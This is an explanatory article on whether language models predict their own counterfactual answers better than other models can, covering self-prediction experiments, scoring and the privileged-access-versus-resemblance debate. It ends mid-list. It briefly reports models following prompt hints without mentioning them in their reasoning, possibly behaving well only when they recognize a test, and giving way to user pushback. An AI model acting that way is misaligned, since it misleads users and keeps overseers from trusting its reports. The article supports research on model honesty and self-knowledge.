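# Does a language model predict its own counterfactual behavior better than others can?

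## Who predicts the model, and from what information

People who rely on a language model often want to know how it would answer a question that nobody has yet asked it. They can predict the answer themselves, have a second model predict it, or ask the model. Researchers disagree about whether the model's own prediction is the best of these. Some hold that a model has privileged access to itself, meaning information about itself that an observer with the same evidence lacks. Others attribute any advantage to similarity, because no other predictor behaves as much like the model as the model itself does. Still others find no advantage once the outside predictor is well informed.

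In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. From this explanation, a reader would expect GPT-4 to also say that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but when asked, it answered no. Researchers call the second question a counterfactual input, and they call predicting the model's answer to it simulation. They score a prediction by whether it matches the model's actual answer, regardless of whether pork belly really is hard to find in Casablanca.

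A model can also try to predict its own behavior. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a school arithmetic problem, and both correctly answered 623. When the researchers added a short misleading statement to the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini did so in all ten. In a separate query, the researchers showed each model the edit and asked whether it would change the answer, and both models said no.

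### Why predict what one could measure

Anyone who can run the model can find out how it would respond to a given input by running it. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) concede in *Looking Inward* that their tasks therefore have no practical application. Most later tests of self-prediction build on their experiments.

The argument for studying prediction anyway is that rerunning the model cannot settle some questions. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model behaved well only because it recognized a test, without writing that it had. No clean edit to the prompt isolates that cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?* that people most need self-explanations, and tools for reading a model's internal states, when they have nothing to check them against. They therefore use prompt edits as a proxy. A method that fails on questions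 with known answers deserves little trust on the others, and a method that succeeds deserves some. They also note that the proxy is only as good as the overlap between the causes that prompt edits can test and the causes people want to find out about.

Another reason is that testing is limited and expensive. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, note that behavioral tests cover a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may encounter, and that long tasks involving tools or several parties are expensive to stage and hard to measure faithfully. Ordinary users also form expectations about a model, whether or not anyone tests those expectations. Chen and colleagues worry that users who misunderstand a system will misuse it or trust it too much.

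### Target, explainer, simulator

Experiments on this question have up to three roles. The target is the model whose behavior the simulator predicts. The simulator may be the target itself, another model or a human. If the experiment uses an explanation, the explainer is the model that wrote it.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave target models short descriptions of real cases from public datasets, such as a patient who may or may not have heart disease, and asked for a verdict and an explanation. A panel of five models then predicted the target's verdict on a counterfactual, which was another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two recorded features, such as the patient's age. In a further test, the researchers replaced the target's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had reached the same verdict.

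| Experiment | Target | Explainer | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | the target | human annotators |
| Mayne and colleagues, main test | 18 models | the target | a panel of five models |
| Mayne and colleagues, swapped explanations | three models from each of five families | a model from another family | panel members from outside both families |
| Zeng and colleagues, main test | each model under test | none | the target |
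| Binder and colleagues | GPT and Llama models | none | the target, or a second model with training on the target's behavior |

"Self versus other" can therefore mean two comparisons. Swapping the explainer shows whether a model's account of itself is more informative than an outsider's. Swapping the simulator shows whether the model predicts itself better than others do. The self-prediction advantage measures this second difference. It is the target's accuracy at predicting itself minus another predictor's accuracy at predicting the target, on the same items and with the same evidence. Success at one comparison does not imply success at the other, since a model could write explanations that help every reader equally, or predict itself well but explain itself badly.

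The word "self" also needs a careful definition. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes an experiment on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. In one condition, a model wrote a sentence and then judged its own temperature. In another, the same model received the prompt and a finished sentence and had to infer the temperature. In a third, a different model did this. If the model does well only when it has just written the sentence, then being the same model is not enough to do well.

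### What the simulator receives

In the studies that give the simulator the least information, it sees only the counterfactual input. Binder and colleagues wrote questions that began "Suppose you were asked the following", gave a prompt, and then asked for a property of the reply, such as its second character or whether the number in it would be even. They didn't ask for the reply itself, because a model could then ignore the preamble and answer the prompt. They also barred the models from reasoning in writing before predicting.

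More often, the simulator knows how the target answered the original question. Mayne and colleagues gave their panel the original case, the target's verdict and the new case. On questions with two possible answers, the panel was right 64 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the target. Karvonen and colleagues supplied the full transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change a particular behavior, and the simulator answered yes or no. This format works well for comparing simulators because researchers can give the same claim to an outside model or to the target, as another turn in its own conversation.

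The predictor may also be given an explanation written by the target, and how much this helps depends a good deal on when the target wrote it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three small open models answered questions about encyclopedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to another question on the same passage. Seeing the step-by-step reasoning that the target wrote before answering raised GPT-5 mini's share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while seeing a short justification written after the answer raised it by 3 to 4 points.

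Finally, the simulator may have a record of the target's past behavior, either as text in the prompt or through fine-tuning, which is further training on examples. Cross-prediction means training a second model on the target's behavior and then testing how well it predicts the target. Blandfort and Pawar measured how much different kinds of evidence help a model predict its own rates of behavior, such as how often, in each subject, it drops a correct answer when the user pushes back. When the model had only a description of the situation, its predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.04, close to none. Giving the model its measured rates on other parts of the same test raised the correlation to 0.19, and giving it the exact test questions raised it to 0.24.

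### Scoring the predictions

Raw accuracy is a poor measure of how well a simulator predicts a model's behavior, because always guessing the most common outcome can score highly. Zeng and colleagues suppose that an edit changes a model's answer in only 5 percent of cases. A simulator that always predicts "no change" is then right 95 percent of the time, even though it can't tell which cases will change. Binder and colleagues use the same check. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80 percent of the time, always guessing "even" is 80 percent accurate. The accuracy of such a constant guess is called the most-common-answer baseline. Zeng and colleagues subtract a baseline of this sort from every score and report the remainder as skill, which is zero or negative for a model that does no better than the constant guess.

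When two simulators predict the same target model, the baseline is the same for both, so it cancels out of the difference between their scores. It still affects whether that difference matters. Suppose a model predicts its own behavior with 70 percent accuracy, an outside predictor reaches 60 percent, and always guessing the same answer reaches 80 percent. The model has a ten-point advantage over the outside predictor, but its predictions are less accurate than the constant guess.

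Explanations need a baseline of their own, since a simulator may have guessed correctly without one. Chen and colleagues reported that about 80 percent of predictions from an explanation matched the model's answer on two-option questions, but they had no figure for predictions made without it. Later work supplies one and reports the simulatability gain:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

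Mayne and colleagues then divide the gain in accuracy by the largest possible gain, which is one minus the accuracy without the explanation. With GPT-5.2 as the target, the panel's accuracy rose from 72.5 percent without the explanation to 82.05 percent with it. That is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or about 35 percent.

The correction changes the ranking of the 18 targets. The panel predicted Gemini 3 Flash most accurately both with explanations, at 82.4 percent, and without them, and the explanations added 7.8 points. The largest gain, 10.8 points, came from the explanations of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model. The gain also depends on which model reads the explanations. Averaged over all targets, they raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B by 11.9 points, from 65 percent, and that of GPT-5 mini by 5.2 points, from 77.9 percent.

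### What distorts a naive comparison

If a model predicts its own answers with 70 percent accuracy and another model predicts them with 60 percent, several things besides self-knowledge could produce the gap.

A model may predict itself better than another model does because it is more capable. A difference in capability can also hide a model's advantage at predicting itself. After Zeng and colleagues trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on one of their prediction tasks, Qwen, the stronger of the two, could predict Llama better than Llama could predict itself.

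A model predicting itself and an outside predictor may not have had the same information. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, moving from a bare description to the exact test questions raised the correlation by 0.20, so a self-predictor that has the questions will look insightful beside an outsider that has only the description. Hidden reasoning can easily create such a gap by accident, because a model that explains its answer may still have its own reasoning in view when the outsider has only the answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) therefore requires an "equally informed" external model.

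Training raises the same issue. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that, without any fine-tuning, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But the other models had seen no examples of the target's behavior, so they could have done worse because they were unfamiliar with it. Binder and colleagues trained the target and the other model on the same number and mix of examples. Because training slightly changed the target's behavior, they trained the other model on the answers the target gave after its own training. Karvonen and colleagues also used identical training sets of 23,944 examples.

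The advantage of resembling the target is harder to remove. A simulator that knows nothing about the target can do well by answering the question itself and assuming that the target would agree, and no other model agrees with the target as often as the target agrees with itself. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) measured this in *The Quine Test*. They gave ten models 110 forced choices and scored how closely one set of choices matched another, with 1 for a perfect match. Without any description of the target, a fresh copy of it scored 0.979, while unrelated models scored about 0.89. In one pairing, reading the target's description of itself lowered another model's score from 0.886 to 0.831, and a fresh copy of the target that read the same description scored 0.929. The copy was 0.098 ahead, although the description had helped neither model.

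One remedy is to test only where models disagree. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) does this for a related task, in which small classifiers use a model's internal states to predict whether the target's answer is correct. However, the items on which models disagree tend to be ones where each model is unsure, and scores fall for every predictor.

A target model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and no simulator can predict this random variation. Binder and colleagues remove most of it by taking the target's answers at temperature zero. Karvonen and colleagues sample 30 responses to each version of a prompt and compare rates. In one case, Google's Gemma misstated what a piece of code does in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters. They count an edit as having an effect only if it changes the rate by at least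 50 percentage points, and as having none if it changes the rate by at most 15. Mayne and colleagues instead calculated how well a perfect simulator, one that always names the target's most likely answer, would do. For Qwen3-32B, it would realize 77.8 percent of the achievable gain, compared with 35.6 percent for the real panel. Randomness does not by itself favor any simulator, but it lowers every simulator's score on an erratic target, so accuracies on two different targets are not comparable.

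### Testing both models on both targets

Capability, at least, has a neat solution. Take two models, A and B, and have each predict both, with the same information and the same training. Write Acc(A→B) for the accuracy of simulator A on target B. The self-prediction advantage is the average of two gaps, each measured on a single target:

advantage = ½ × { [Acc(A→A) − Acc(B→A)] + [Acc(B→B) − Acc(A→B)] }

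The following accuracies are invented.

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 66% | 70% |
| Simulator B | 50% | 66% |

A researcher who tested only target A would find that it predicts itself 16 points better than the outsider does. Testing only target B would show the outsider ahead by 4 points. The average of the two gaps is (16 − 4) / 2 = 6 points. The table was constructed by giving A a 10-point lead at predicting any target and giving each model a 6-point bonus for predicting itself. A's lead adds to the gap on target A (6 + 10 = 16) and subtracts from the gap on target B (6 − 10 = −4), so it cancels in the average. Target B is also 10 points easier to predict than target A, but this doesn't affect the gaps because each one compares predictors on the same target.

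The cancellation works only if A's lead is equally large on both targets. Binder and colleagues rule out capability as the explanation only if the advantage appears in both directions, so a positive average is not enough. The invented table would fail that test because A predicts B better than B predicts itself.

Subtraction does not remove the effect of resemblance. Each model resembles itself more than it resembles the other, so resemblance raises the two self-prediction cells of the table, which privileged access would also raise. The choice of models can make this worse. Binder and colleagues picked pairs with similar capabilities that behave differently on the test tasks, which stops an outsider from scoring well merely by agreeing with the target. But the more the two models differ, the larger the gap that resemblance alone would produce.

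## The case that models have privileged access to their own behavior

A language model's answer depends on the prompt and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. When the model is asked how it would respond to a prompt, it uses the same weights that it would use to respond, so it could in principle compute what it would say. An outsider has to estimate the response from examples of what the model has done before.

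An outsider who knew all of a model's training data might still predict its behavior less well than the model itself could. Training starts from random weights, as Binder and colleagues note in the discussion under their forum post *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* (2024), so the data alone do not determine how the finished model behaves. Their paper also argues that a model probably has some means of decoding its own internal states, because it uses them whenever it produces an answer. A human or a second model would have to learn to decode them.

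These arguments show only that a model could know itself better than others do. To test whether it does, Binder and colleagues define a model as introspecting on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. Knowing that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 doesn't count, because many models can work it out. Knowing "I am GPT-4o" probably doesn't count either, since GPT-4o is likely to have met that fact in its training data or its prompt. Knowing "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" could count if the training data contained no corrections of the model's arithmetic, but not if it contained many, because another model could draw the same conclusion from them.

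The experiments only approximate this definition. Binder and colleagues gave the outsider thousands of examples of the target's behavior instead of all the target's training data, and assumed these would serve about as well. They also acknowledge that one outsider's failure does not prove the fact was impossible to work out.

### Training models to predict themselves

In 2024, Binder and colleagues ran a four-step experiment on GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, all of which newer models have since surpassed.

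1. They gave the target ordinary prompts and recorded its answers. Some prompts asked it to finish a sentence from Wikipedia or to name the next country in a list. Others were multiple-choice science questions, or choices between making more money and treating customers fairly.
2. They worked out a property of each answer, such as its second character, its first word, whether it began with a vowel, or whether it was the more wealth-seeking option. If the target continued the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Honduras", the second character was "o".
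3. They fine-tuned the target on about 30,000 examples, each pairing a hypothetical question about an answer with the correct property.
4. They tested the target on six datasets that they had kept out of training, including lists of animals, sentences from stories, and exam questions from a wide range of subjects.

The test used the same properties as training, but its prompts came from different sources. A model that had learned to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions now had to predict the second character of the next animal it would name, so memorizing training answers would not help.

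Before this training, the models predicted themselves about as well as the most-common-answer baseline. Training raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on the new datasets from 32.6 to 49.4 percent, Llama's from 26.4 to 48.5 percent, and GPT-3.5's from 16.3 to 37.3 percent. Part of this gain does not reflect self-knowledge, because the researchers counted refusals as wrong predictions and untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, sometimes on the grounds that a language model cannot predict what it would have said.

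Improvement with training doesn't show privileged access, because any model might learn the target's habits from 30,000 examples. The researchers therefore gave a second model the same training on the target's behavior, and then repeated the comparison with the roles reversed. For Llama and GPT-4o the results were:

| | Target: Llama 70B | Target: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator: Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
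| Simulator: GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Putting these figures into the two-way formula gives:

advantage = ½ × [(48.5 − 31.8) + (49.4 − 36.6)] = ½ × (16.7 + 12.8) ≈ 14.8 points

Both gaps are positive, so each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, but this gave it no visible help in predicting Llama, where the gap was larger. If the formula's assumption of a constant lead holds, Llama was the better predictor by about 2 points.

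GPT-4 also predicted itself better than an outsider did. GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points, which is statistically significant (p = 0.002) but too small to matter much. The advantage disappeared on new prompts from the datasets used in training, and Binder and colleagues suggest that more capable models could predict GPT-3.5 better than it predicted itself.

### Simpler explanations for the gap

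To check whether GPT-4o needed more examples, Binder and colleagues varied how much of Llama's behavior it saw in training. Its accuracy rose from 30.8 percent with 1,000 examples to 35.2 percent with 10,000, then leveled off at 35.1 percent with 30,000. That is a few points above the 31.8 percent in the main comparison, and it reduces Llama's lead from 17 points to about 13. The gap is still large, and the plateau suggests that more examples of the same kind would not have closed it.

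The wording of the questions might also have put the outside model at a disadvantage. GPT-4o was trained on questions about what "you" would answer, although the correct answers described a different model. Binder and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 as the target by replacing "you" with "another model". GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 34.9 to 35.7 percent, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6 percent accuracy.

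A third possibility is that the target follows simple rules, such as always repeating the last item in a list. But the outsider saw the same examples, so a capable outsider should have learned such a rule too.

The target may already have had some memorized knowledge of itself before the experiment, which is harder to rule out. Binder and colleagues argue against this because the models predicted poorly before fine-tuning, with only GPT-4o scoring slightly above the baseline. The refusals weaken that argument, because a model that declines to answer may still have the knowledge. A reader of the forum post took the same low accuracy as evidence against privileged access, arguing that a model with real access to itself would not need training to use it. Binder and colleagues replied that ordinary training probably includes few questions of this kind, so fine-tuning may draw out an existing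 ability. They suggest that the flat learning curve fits this account, since doing so should take fewer examples than building a new ability. They add that earlier, unpublished runs showed a similarly flat curve for self-prediction.

### Predicting how likely each answer is

The strongest sign that the trained models draw on something beyond their examples is their calibration, meaning how well their predicted frequencies match real ones. Suppose a model, asked to name an animal, says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. The second character of its answer is then "a" 70 percent of the time, so a perfectly calibrated predictor asked for that character would say "a" 70 percent of the time. The training examples didn't include such frequencies, only the property of the target model's most likely answer.

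For 1,000 new prompts, Binder and colleagues sampled the answer and the prediction 20 times each and measured the average distance between predicted and actual frequencies. When the task was to predict the second character of the next animal, Llama's average distance was 23.0 without training, 21.3 after cross-prediction training and 8.7 after self-prediction training. The models also matched the frequencies of their second and third most likely answers. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a second choice can never have a probability above 50 percent, which leaves less room for error.

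The calibration result holds more widely for GPT-4o than for Llama. The table gives the average distance for four properties.

| Property | GPT-4o, self-prediction | GPT-4o, cross-prediction | Llama, self-prediction | Llama, cross-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 6.2 | 22.7 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
| Second character | 12.5 | 20.9 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| Ethical stance | 6.9 | 42.4 | 25.3 | 19.5 |
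| Option within a given set | 11.9 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 17.0 |

Llama's self-prediction was worse calibrated than cross-prediction on ethical stance, such as whether to favor short-term gain, and slightly worse than no training (24.8).

### How a model could predict itself without writing anything

Binder and colleagues propose a mechanism called self-simulation to explain these results. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes one forward pass, a single run of the input through the network's layers. Suppose the researchers ask the target what the second character of its reply would be if someone asked it to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If asked to complete the phrase directly, the target would write "Fuji". According to the hypothesis, the earlier layers compute "Fuji" as usual and later layers extract its second character, so the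 target writes "u" without first writing "Fuji".

This is why the researchers barred written reasoning. A model that could first write its answer, "Fuji", would then only have to pick out a letter. In the forum discussion, they report that models are much more accurate when asked only to reproduce their answers. GPT-3.5 could do this fairly well but struggled to extract a property of the answer, which suggests that it failed at extracting the property rather than at predicting the answer.

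Self-simulation predicts that a model will do well when the property depends on the start of a short answer, because one forward pass is enough to compute the first token. Anything further on is harder. The second word depends on the first, so the model would have to compute both, in order, within a single pass. Accuracy falls in the way this predicts:

| After self-prediction training | First | Second | Third |
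|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, character | 58.4% | 49.3% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o, word | 61.6% | 15.1% | 8.6% |
| Llama 70B, character | 63.7% | 47.7% | 30.0% |
| Llama 70B, word | 67.3% | 12.2% | 6.1% |

Characters fall off more slowly than words, as one would expect if the first few characters often belong to the same token.

A detail in a long answer, such as the main character's name in a 500-word story, may depend on many tokens that the model has not yet written, each of which depends on those before it. Binder and colleagues asked models to predict a character's name in a story they would write, the length of a reply, or whether their film review would be favorable. Most models failed to beat the baseline.

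The pattern fits the hypothesis but does not prove it. Later words are harder for anyone to predict, because the number of possible continuations grows with each word. The researchers also did not look inside the models to see whether "Fuji" appears there. They suggest that others do this with Llama, whose weights are public.

The film review raises a different problem. One commenter on the forum post pointed out that a person who dislikes violent films doesn't need to write a review of a slasher film to predict that it would be negative. A model with a general picture of its own tastes should be able to do the same. A co-author replied that such facts are a poor test of privileged access, since another model could learn them from the same record of behavior. The privileged-access claim is therefore fairly narrow, covering what the model would compute in response to a given prompt but not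 its character or habits.

The same commenter suspected that training had merely taught the models to skip the hypothetical. A trained model would then treat "what would be the third letter of your response?" as "what is the third letter of the answer?", and so answer an ordinary question in two steps. Binder and colleagues partly accept this. They do not claim that anything elaborate or self-aware is going on, but they say that even this strategy can teach a model something true about itself. A person can learn whether they are a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, by imagining a runaway trolley and noticing what they would do. Similarly, a model that works out its own choice about charging customers for software updates, and then classifies that choice as wealth-seeking, has found out something that differs from model to model. Proponents of the resemblance view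 dispute that answering a question oneself amounts to access to oneself.

### Where the advantage disappears

Binder and colleagues also tested questions closer to those people might want a model to answer about itself. In one test, the target answers a multiple-choice question, the user asks "Are you sure?", and the simulator predicts whether the target will change its answer. Giving way to such pressure is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Llama trained on its own behavior was right 74.5 percent of the time, against a baseline of 50 percent, but GPT-4o trained on Llama's behavior was right 76.5 percent of the time. Binder and colleagues also found no advantage when models predicted whether an opinion inserted in the prompt would sway them. The sycophancy figures come from the first version of the paper, and the 2025 conference version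 leaves them out.

This null result is harder to reconcile with the view than the failures on stories and reviews are. Self-simulation explains why a model cannot predict a long answer, but in the researchers' sample question the target's first answer is already given, and the simulator only has to predict whether a single letter would change. The task was not too hard either, since both simulators beat the baseline by about 25 points. They probably tied because giving way under pressure is a regular habit, which an outsider can learn from examples as well as the target can. The target's advantage in the main experiment came from details such as the second letter of an animal's name, which an outsider can learn much less about from past examples.

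Skill at self-prediction did not transfer well to other kinds of self-knowledge either. Binder and colleagues tested GPT-4o, after training it to predict itself, on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. It scored 0.48, against 0.49 for a version trained on similar tasks without self-prediction. It did clearly better on predicting tokens, scoring 0.41 against 0.26, but that task is almost the same as the training. Tests of whether copies of the model could coordinate without communicating showed no clear gain. However, further fine-tuning that changed GPT-4o's answers also shifted its predictions toward the new answers, which Binder and colleagues count as indirect evidence of introspection.

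### Training models to explain their own computations

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) looks for privileged access to a model's internal computations instead of its answers. It proposes the "privileged access hypothesis", that a model trained to explain its own internal computations will do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. The "self" here differs slightly from that of Binder and colleagues, because the researchers leave the target model unchanged and fine-tune a copy to explain it, so the explainer is not quite the same model as the target. They accept that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, but consider it more useful to explain existing models than to insist on the strict version.

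They trained explainers on three tasks, each with a correct answer that the researchers could obtain by measurement or by an established method.

Researchers can break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to certain inputs, such as the names of cities. An explainer model receives a feature as a list of numbers, inserted where a word would normally go, and describes what the feature responds to. To score the description, a separate model uses it to predict how strongly the feature will respond to each word of a test passage, and the researchers correlate those predictions with the actual responses.

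In activation patching, the target reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace part of its internal state with the state it had when reading "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the target's next word changes and, if so, to what.

**Input ablation.** The researchers remove part of the prompt, in this case a hint, and the explainer predicts whether and how the answer changes.

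Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.1 out of 100 at explaining its own features, while Qwen3-8B scored 40.6 at explaining the same features. Llama also outscored the reference labels it was trained on, which scored 43.3, because those labels contain errors. The gap between the models was wider on a task outside their training, explaining Llama's whole internal state at a given word, where Llama scored 49.7 and Qwen scored 21.1.

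Llama also needed less training. With 0.8 percent of the training features, it reached 71 percent of its final score, while Qwen reached 35 percent of its own, lower final score. A model scored the descriptions by comparing them with the reference labels. Li and colleagues speculate that a model explaining itself can reuse circuits it already has and needs training only to put their contents into words. Binder and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their models stopped improving with more examples.

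Activation patching produced a gap in both directions. The figures below are the share of items where the explainer got both parts of the prediction right.

| Task | Target | Target's own copy | Other model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | +9.9 |
| Activation patching | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | +6.9 |
| Input ablation | Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 14.6% | +48.1 |
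| Input ablation | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18.2% | 33.1% | −14.9 |

The average advantage on activation patching is 8.4 points, and reading the inserted internal state contributed surprisingly little to it. When Li and colleagues withheld that state, Qwen's score on itself fell only from 64.0 to 59.9 percent and Llama's from 48.6 to 45.2 percent. Each model still predicted itself better than the other model predicted it with the state. Much of the skill must therefore come from the prompt's text and from what the explainer can work out about the target's likely response to it.

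### The hint task

Input ablation is the closest of the three to the question of how a model would answer a changed prompt. Li and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: A" to four-option multiple-choice questions, choosing the letter at random. They ran the target with and without the hint, then selected questions so that its answer changed in roughly half of them. The explainer saw the question with the hint and had to predict whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and what the new answer would be. Li and colleagues chose this setting because earlier researchers had found that models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning.

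Both models did badly before training. Qwen predicted a change in its answer only 0.4 percent of the time, and Llama repeated the letter in the hint 82 percent of the time. Training raised Qwen's share of fully correct predictions about itself from 30.2 to 62.7 percent, but Llama's fell slightly, from 21.0 to 18.2 percent. Llama became better at predicting whether its answer would change, but it named the right answer only about a quarter of the time, which is what random guessing among four options would give.

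Qwen predicted Llama much better than Llama predicted itself. Li and colleagues still see privileged access here, because each model did better on itself than on the other. Llama scored 18.2 percent on itself and 14.6 percent on Qwen, while Qwen scored 62.7 percent on itself and 33.1 percent on Llama. Li and colleagues conclude that privileged access matters a good deal but that a large enough difference in ability can outweigh it.

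The two-way formula gives an average advantage of (48.1 − 14.9) / 2 = 16.6 points, but this figure is less reliable than the one for Llama and GPT-4o. The advantage appears in only one direction, and the stronger predictor is unlikely to have the same lead on both targets when one of the two models guesses at random on half of the task. Nearly all of the average comes from Qwen predicting itself better than it predicts Llama. Qwen may have privileged access to its own behavior, or it may simply be easier to predict for any model that can do the task. Llama was too weak a predictor to distinguish these explanations, and only a test with another capable explainer could do so. Qwen and Llama were almost equally good at predicting whether Llama's answer would change, scoring 59.4 and 58.2 when changed and unchanged cases counted equally. A later search on broader data did not find the effect.

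### Stronger explainers and close relatives

Li and colleagues compared explainers most fully on feature descriptions, always with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. Each score is the correlation described above, multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | New features | Whole internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (copy of the target) | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (previous version) | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (same model, further trained to follow instructions) | 42.7 | 46.9 |
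| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a pre-trained translation layer | 45.2 | 33.8 |

A model about nine times the size of the target explained the target worse than the target's own copy did. Ability alone evidently does not make a good explainer, which agrees with GPT-4o's failure to predict Llama. But the larger model's internal states also differ in size from the target's, so the researchers had to add a layer, which the copy did not need, to translate the target's states into the larger model's format. The larger model did badly when this layer started from random values. When the researchers first trained the layer to line up the two models' states, the larger model's score on new features rose to match the copy's, and its score on whole internal states nearly tripled but remained well below the copy's. Translation therefore caused some of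 the larger model's disadvantage, and it may or may not explain the remaining gap.

The most telling case is Llama 3 8B, a separate model with the same architecture as the target and slightly different training. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between its scores and those of the target's own copy. If privileged access means information that only the model itself has, a closely related model should not do equally well. Li and colleagues use the term more loosely, proposing that an explainer does better the more its internal activity resembles the target's. Their measurements of a subset of the models suggest that this is true. On that definition, access to a model is a matter of degree, and closely related models have nearly as much of it as the model itself.

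## The case that the advantage comes from resemblance

Llama 3 8B explained the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B about as well as a copy of Llama 3.1 8B did. Some researchers think that a model likewise predicts itself well because no other model is as similar to it, and that a similar enough model would do nearly as well.

### How resemblance alone produces an advantage

Suppose every simulator, including the target, predicts the target's answer to a changed question by giving its own answer to that question. None has seen any record of the target's behavior, and none inspects its own internal states. The target's answers to the same question match 95 percent of the time, and random variation explains the rest. A second model gives the target's answer 75 percent of the time. The target's self-prediction advantage is then 95 − 75 = 20 points.

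Testing both models on both targets does not remove this advantage. Two models agree with each other equally often in both directions, so the second model predicts itself with 95 percent accuracy and the target predicts the second model with 75 percent accuracy:

advantage = ½ × [(95 − 75) + (95 − 75)] = 20 points

Each model predicts itself better than the other model does, a pattern that Binder and colleagues treat as evidence of introspection. Replacing the second model with one that agrees with the target 90 percent of the time would reduce the advantage to 5 points, although the target has not changed. Babu and colleagues found a gap of this kind between real models in a forced-choice test.

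Training the outsider on the target's behavior should narrow the gap. The second model in the example gets 25 of 100 questions wrong. If training corrected 10 of those errors, the model would reach 85 percent and the gap would be 10 points. Binder and colleagues found gaps of 13 to 17 points between Llama and GPT-4o even after such training. Resemblance can explain those gaps only if examples cannot teach most of the differences between the two models. This is plausible for details such as the second letter of the next animal in a list, which a model that tends to name the same animals would often get right.

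### What would separate resemblance from access

Both views predict that a model will predict itself better than a very different model can. They disagree about an outsider that closely resembles the target. If resemblance explains everything, accuracy should rise smoothly with similarity, and the target's own accuracy should fall on the same trend. If the target also has privileged access, its accuracy should jump above the trend, because even a near-identical model lacks that access. In symbols:

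accuracy of A at predicting B = a + b × similarity(A, B) + c × same(A, B)

Here same(A, B) is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b measures how much resemblance helps, and c measures how much being the same model helps beyond that. If the advantage comes from resemblance alone, b should be positive and c zero, whereas c should be positive if models have privileged access to themselves.

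For example, suppose four outsiders agree with the target on 75, 80, 85 and 90 percent of questions, and predict its answers to indirect questions with 60, 64, 68 and 72 percent accuracy. Accuracy rises by 4 points for every 5 points of agreement, so a simulator that agrees with the target 95 percent of the time should reach 76 percent. If the target predicts itself with 76 percent accuracy, resemblance accounts for all of its advantage. If it reaches 84 percent, the extra 8 points are a same-model effect.

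The target is more similar to itself than any other model is, so the test depends on how closely the most similar outsider matches it. If that outsider agrees with the target 80 percent of the time, the trend could bend upward anywhere above 80 percent, which would look like a same-model effect. The best outsiders are therefore models very similar to the target, such as those trained on the same data with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.

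### Testing models on their own knowledge of language

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran this test on 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families. They used models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and did not fine-tune any of them.

They chose language because it offers a direct measure of what a model "knows". A language model assigns a probability to every string of words, so researchers can check whether it finds "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" more probable than "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk". The size of the difference shows how strong the preference is. They call this the direct method:

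direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked each model about the same sentences in words, for example "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", with the options labeled 1 and 2. The prompted preference is the difference between the log probabilities the model gives to the answers "1" and "2". They averaged it over both orders of the sentences, in case a model favored the first option.

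If a model can introspect, its prompted preferences should track its own direct preferences more closely than they track another model's. Song and colleagues therefore calculated, for every pair of models A and B, the correlation between A's prompted preferences and B's direct preferences. This correlation replaces accuracy in the equation above.

They measured similarity in two ways. One was a ranking of relationships, from most to least similar:

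1. the same model
2. seed variants of one model
3. a base model and its instruction-trained version
4. other members of the same family
5. unrelated models

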